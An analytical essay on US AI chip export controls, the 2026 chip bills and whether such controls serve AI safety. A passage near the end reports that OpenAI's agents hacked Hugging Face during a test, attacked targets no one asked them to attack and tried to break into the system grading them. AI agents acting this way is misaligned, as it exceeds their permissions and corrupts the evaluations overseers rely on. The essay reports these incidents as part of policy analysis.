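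Other Republicans opposed the rule from the start. Senator Ted Cruz said it would crush American leadership in semiconductors. In April 2025 seven Republican senators, led by Pete Ricketts, asked the Commerce Secretary to withdraw it and propose an alternative before the May deadline. In their letter, which Senator Roger Wicker's office published in full as *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the senators predicted that buyers in Tier 2 would turn to "unregulated, cheap substitutes" from China or develop technology outside American control. Allen answered the prediction about Chinese substitutes. The senators overstated the restrictions when they wrote that only Tier 1 countries would have access to American technology, since their letter also describes the amounts that Tier 2 could buy.

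The senators found it inexplicable that Israel was in Tier 2. Allen had offered the explanation that BIS chose Tier 1 countries partly for their record of stopping smuggling, and that a lot of smuggling had passed through Israel. The senators did not object to the rule's treatment of China, writing that Tier 3 countries were "already rightly restricted".

After the administration promised to replace the rule, two senators tried to save parts of it. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published in July, Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, agreed with critics that the rule was "overly complicated and burdensome". But they wanted the replacement to encourage companies to keep most of the computing power for training advanced models in the United States, and to impose strict security requirements on data centers abroad. They gave much the same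 reasons as Anthropic, including the examples of semiconductors, solar panels and batteries, but put more emphasis on American jobs.

Moolenaar's own position shifted between 2025, when he wanted to win countries over by setting conditions on chips, and 2026, when he was more worried about losing them by withholding chips. In an August letter quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar: AI Chipmaker End-User Restrictions Undermined by Loopholes* (2026), he called the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule "an important action", because the rule had threatened American exports of AI technology to allies and partners. The change of administration probably played a part in the shift, since promoting AI exports was now the policy of a president from his own party.

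Moolenaar remained a hawk on China. In the same letter, he asked BIS to confirm that the Foundry Due Diligence Rule was still in force. That rule requires chip manufacturers such as TSMC to check who their customers really are before exporting advanced dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits. Huawei had used a front company to obtain millions of these dies in 2023 and 2024. BIS had folded the due diligence rule into the Diffusion Rule, so when it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, manufacturers were unsure whether they still had to check. Moolenaar wanted a worldwide license requirement for these exports. He objected to limits on what ordinary buyers in friendly countries could import, but this control targeted Chinese front companies and did not limit those buyers' imports.

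### Chip sales to China and the bills of 2026

The hawks were less united when the administration began to allow chip sales to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 there if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue, and BIS changed its licensing policy in January. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* describes a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing the day after BIS's change. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, warned that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell freely, but he defended the new policy's conditions, such as the ban on military users. Its senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, called the policy a strategic mistake. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, said the ban on military use would be very difficult,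 if not impossible, to enforce.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Lawfare, went furthest, arguing for a ban on all AI chip exports to China. In practice, few H200s have gone there. Beijing discouraged purchases, and Nvidia reported that these sales made up less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

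Congress responded with three bills. American Compass, a conservative group that supports them, lists the votes by which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its versions:

| Bill | Main purpose | Committee vote in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and other countries of concern, and tighten licensing of weaker ones | 42–2, January 21 |
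| Chip Security Act | Require a way to verify the location of advanced chips | 42–0, March 26 |
| MATCH Act | Bring allies' controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones | 36–8, April 22 |

The AI OVERWATCH Act would write into law a ban that the administration already applies to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. The Senate version would keep the ban for 18 months, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), which reprints a release from the bill's sponsor, Republican Jim Banks. Since the ban already exists, the main effect on Blackwell sales would be to stop the president from allowing them. For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify that a sale would not reduce American supply or give unauthorized users remote access. The House version would give Congress 30 days to review a proposed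 license and the power to block it by joint resolution, a procedure borrowed from arms sales, according to FDD Action (2026).

Some of the sponsors had wanted the Diffusion Rule withdrawn. Ricketts, who led the April 2025 letter, is the lead sponsor of the MATCH Act and, according to FDD Action, an original cosponsor of the Senate's AI OVERWATCH Act with Warren and Banks. Wicker also signed the letter. As chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, he agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill. Moolenaar has also backed the MATCH Act.

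The Chip Security Act comes closest to a worldwide control, and it includes the location checks that IAPS recommended. It would also apply to chips sent to friendly countries, but would not limit how many they could buy. Industry groups still raised a version of the drift objection. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, wrote that the bill would reinforce the impression that foreigners cannot trust American technology. The objection is weaker against tracking than against caps, because a buyer who keeps the chips where they belong loses only some privacy. Roll Call, citing Axios, described Anthropic as a notable exception to the industry's lobbying against the bills.

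The White House also opposed them in the summer of 2026, Semafor reported, even though Banks presented his bill as support for Trump's policy. A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied with White House backing to remove a similar Banks measure from the defense bill. That measure, the GAIN AI Act, would have required companies to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China.

The bills' prospects improved during the Megaspeed affair. On December 3, 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips "are being smuggled" into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nineteen months earlier, Nvidia had mocked Anthropic's smuggling stories. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut."

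The same day, Scott approved adding all three bills to the defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the negotiators needed. They had amended the AI OVERWATCH Act to include language against remote access. They had also softened the MATCH Act, replacing an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that the Dutch company ASML and others get US permission first. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but as of December 4 it had not released the final text of this one.

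## Whether worldwide chip controls serve AI safety as well as national security

Most supporters of the Diffusion Rule argued from competition with China. Whether the same controls would also make AI safer depends partly on which of three aims "safety" refers to:

- **Preventing misuse.** Hostile states, terrorists or criminals could use AI to make weapons, attack computer networks or repress people.
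- **Preventing loss of control.** AI systems could act against their developers' intentions in ways that people cannot correct or stop.
- **Easing the race.** Developers who fear falling behind could skip tests and release models too early.

Preventing misuse of AI overlaps heavily with national security. Preventing companies from losing control of a model or cutting corners overlaps less, since American companies can do either, just as Chinese ones can.

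In its April 2025 comment, Anthropic based its case only on the risk of misuse and on American advantage. It warned about biological weapons and cyberattacks but never mentioned loss of control. The closest it came was to call its own systems "reliable, interpretable, and steerable". The dangers BIS listed in the rule's preamble were also forms of misuse. Anthropic probably chose these arguments to suit its audience, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worked on the risks of AI since 2016 and often writes about losing control of AI.

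The fuller safety argument comes from Amodei's essays, Anthropic's later papers and academic work on computing power. It is roughly that the most dangerous models need a very large amount of compute, which governments can control because chips are easy to count and come from few suppliers. According to this argument, models are also harder to steal from data centers in the United States and allied countries, and a lead over China gives American developers time to slow down for safety.

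### Cheaper training and the need for compute

In December 2024 and January 2025, DeepSeek released two models that came close to American ones, and reported a training cost of about $6 million for the first, V3. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei replied that this was roughly the normal rate of progress. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold each year, and DeepSeek had matched American models seven to ten months older. Developers put such savings into better models, so the best ones keep getting more expensive. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars.

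This is a good answer to the question of who will lead. It is a weaker answer on misuse, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous when it becomes cheap. At Amodei's rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost

$1,000,000,000 ÷ 4³ ≈ $16 million

in three years. Chip controls can therefore delay dangerous abilities from spreading but can't prevent it. They do even less about specialized models that are dangerous without much computing power, a limit that Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledge.

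A delay is still useful if defenders take advantage of the time. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic reported in May that Firefox's developers had used the model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But Kimi K3's progress by July suggests that the head start may be short.

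### What governments can do with countable chips

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why computing power is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Training a large model takes thousands of chips in data centers that use a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Suppliers can refuse to sell someone a chip, whereas anyone can copy data, algorithms or a finished model. Computing power is easy to measure and report. Only a few companies design advanced chips, manufacture them or make the equipment needed to manufacture them.

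Lennart Heim and Janet Egan, who later analyzed the Diffusion Rule and its aftermath for RAND and CNAS, co-wrote the paper. Anthropic cited it in its 2025 comment only for a figure on the growth of training compute. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the Senate that December, came closer to the paper's argument by calling access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant "controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

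Sastry and colleagues discuss how governments could use this control to track who is developing advanced AI, steer chips toward some developers and away from others, and enforce rules against reckless development. The Diffusion Rule mainly steered chips, based on country and the location of a company's headquarters. BIS would also have learned more about who had them, through facility reports and, according to CSIS, a requirement that approved operators notify the authorities when someone trained an advanced model. But no one would have had to show that a model was safe in order to get chips.

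The paper also warns that controls give people reasons to evade them and give countries reasons to build separate supply chains. This is a worse problem for safety than lost sales, because if Tier 2 countries moved to chips that the US government could not count, the government would lose the means of oversight that makes computing power attractive to regulate. The paper recommends exempting small-scale computing, as the rule's license-free threshold partly did.

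### Protection from theft

Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards. CSIS counted 19 requirements that universal operators had to meet, the strictest of which concerned the security of weights. For instance, operators had to limit how quickly data could leave a system and allow access to models only through narrow interfaces, which would have made weights harder to steal.

The protection came from the security conditions, though, and only partly from the location. An American developer that kept its chips and models in the United States and sought no special status would not have had to meet those conditions, because storing a model there is not an export. Congress could require the same security of American developers directly. Guarding the weights also does not prevent distillation, which requires only a model's answers.

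### Whether a lead buys time

In his January 2025 essay, Amodei described two possible worlds for 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, both countries would have powerful AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more talent and money into military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. Amodei thought this temporary lead might become durable, because AI can help build better AI. He did not argue that a lead would let anyone slow down. Making the lead durable in this way requires the leader to keep going at full speed, because a developer that slows down for safety gives up some of its lead.

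By 2026 Amodei wanted to use part of the lead for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down, partly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it for alignment, which means making AI systems act as their developers intend. He argued that earlier models had been too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cheating, but that current ones were capable enough to study.

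In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would include a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model could help improve future ones. Amodei rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and wanted the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei also wrote that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that he endorsed the three chip bills before Congress.

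How large a lead could chip controls produce? Anthropic's estimate in May was 12 to 24 months. It also cited a study which found that tighter restrictions would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. A rough calculation from that figure gives a similar range. A factor of 11 is about 3.46 doublings. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months, as Egan reported, a developer with an eleventh of the compute will match today's best models in

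3.46 × 8 ≈ 28 months.

If its training compute also triples each year, as Anthropic said Chinese labs' had done since 2021, it gains 1.5 doublings a year from algorithms and about 1.58 from extra compute, so it needs only

3.46 ÷ (1.5 + 1.58) ≈ 1.1 years,

or about 13 months. Distillation would shorten both times.

The best figures on what slowing down would cost come from a critic of Amodei. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes for the AI Futures Project, which models how fast AI will progress. He estimated how far each measure would push back two milestones:

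| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic is trying out | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These figures are medians of wide distributions. Anthropic also postponed a training run by six weeks. Lifland's model predicts that this will delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days.

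Anthropic estimated the American lead in May 2026 as "at least several months". That might cover the two-month delay, but the longer delay could use up most of the lead. The lead could shrink by less than the length of the delay, because a Chinese lab that learns from American models has less to learn from when American developers slow down.

Lifland thinks these measures are far too small. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and, since the American lead is "nowhere near that long", probably also an agreement with China. Chip controls could not provide that much time. They matter most for safety if the necessary delay is longer than the lead the United States already has but shorter than the lead they could create, which is roughly between several months and two years. Amodei's "year or two" is in that range. Whether he or Lifland is closer to the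 truth depends on how hard alignment turns out to be, which no one can yet measure well.

Even if Amodei is right, his argument supports chip controls on China more than it supports the Diffusion Rule. The measures that Anthropic thought could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months did not include country caps.

### The race objection

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it for safety. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the dangerous race is the one among technology companies for customers and investors, and points out that Anthropic is winning it. A larger lead over China does not ease that race. The Diffusion Rule might even have intensified it by leaving American companies more chips to compete with.

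By late 2026, the US government had done little to slow these companies. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that legislation had largely stalled and that President Trump had dismissed calls for regulation, although Democrats were about to take control of Congress. Some companies have slowed voluntarily. Besides Anthropic's short delays, there was a pause at OpenAI, which stopped training its most capable models in September, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026).

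The other half of the objection concerns how China would respond to an overwhelming American advantage. Bauschard (2026) raises this question in *The Race to What?*, but accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. A government that expects permanent inferiority has a strong reason to hurry. Amodei gave Beijing grounds to expect this in January 2025, when he wrote that the United States and its allies might take a "commanding and long-lasting lead".

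Anthropic argues, on the contrary, that close competition makes companies rush and governments reluctant to regulate, and that talks with China go best when the United States is far ahead. Both effects are plausible, because a wide gap takes pressure off the leader and puts it on the follower. The follower's haste then has less effect on who first builds a dangerous model, but it still matters a year or two later, when the follower builds one too.

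Chip controls could make an agreement to slow AI development harder or easier to reach. A country that is far behind has good reason to want the leader to slow down, but little reason to accept a deal that keeps it behind. The United States could, however, offer to relax its controls in exchange for limits on both sides. Amodei describes verification as a challenge for any such agreement, and records of where chips are would help with it. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, even though the United States still banned sales of its best chips to China. Chip controls therefore don't rule out modest cooperation, though a hotline requires much less of either side than a slowdown would.

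The critics most worried about AI safety are not the main opponents of chip controls on China. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and criticizes it for racing, yet he supports the three chip bills, based on what he knows of them. Lifland would first pause AI research and try hard for an international deal. If that failed, he would have American companies proceed as slowly as they could without losing to China, while looking for ways to slow China down. He also favors capping AI companies' computing power for research. Like export controls, such a cap would depend on being able to count chips, but unlike them it would apply to the American companies in the lead.

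### Four test cases

Consider a careful laboratory in Switzerland, a Tier 2 country. The rule initially controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and if a training run achieves 40 percent of that speed, Switzerland's whole country cap could produce such a model in

10²⁶ ÷ (49,901 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 5.1 million seconds,

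or about 59 days. With the 1,700 chips that a buyer could import each year without a license, one year's purchase would take 4.7 years to do the same work. The laboratory would therefore have needed a large part of the national cap or approval as a national operator. BIS would have examined its security and its Chinese suppliers before approving it, but no rule gave it credit for training models carefully. Limiting the number of advanced developers might ease the race, and a small group could agree on safety standards more easily. This way of limiting it would have kept out careful laboratories along with careless ones.

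The Diffusion Rule would have concentrated advanced training in the United States without requiring developers to do it more carefully. Even a careless American laboratory would have faced no new limits on its chips at home. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Amodei wrote in September that they had attacked targets no one asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that was grading them. *The Pacing of the Frontier* adds that OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to a shared message board, which the company discovered only after the hack. Amodei acknowledged less severe incidents elsewhere, including at Anthropic. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September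 and wrote that neither was "acting responsibly".

The safety argument is stronger when applied to Chinese firms that rent chips abroad. CSIS expected one data center company, DayOne, to add 415 megawatts in Malaysia by 2026, much of it for ByteDance. The country cap and the conditions on approved operators would have made this kind of renting harder. Anthropic reported that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Less computing power for these firms would probably reduce misuse, unless they responded by spending even less on safety. But the November 2026 rule deals with the renting more directly,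 without capping what Swiss or Indian buyers can import.

The rule's exemption for published weights worked against its purpose of preventing misuse. The rule restricted sending a powerful closed model abroad, even to a company that would guard it, but allowed developers to publish equally powerful weights. Users can remove the safeguards from a published model, and no one can recall it. CSIS warned that the exemption would encourage developers in Tier 2 countries to publish, because publishing a model trained on American chips freed it from export controls. A Chinese firm training a model in Malaysia would have had the same incentive.

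Harithas, who wrote the CSIS paper, doubted that many Tier 2 developers could use this "escape valve". They would probably have to rent the computing power for such large models, and a provider might refuse because it could not check in advance that they would publish the weights. Refusal is likely where many buyers share a country's cap, but a government could avoid this by giving most of its cap to one developer. Harithas also expected the chip shortage to push developers toward efficient open models, many of them Chinese. He suggested that the United States offer vetted foreign researchers monitored access to university computers and certify open models that meet security standards.

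BIS removed the control on weights in November 2026, which also removed this reason to publish them. Anyone can still download a published model, and chip controls can limit only how many copies they run and how much further they train it.
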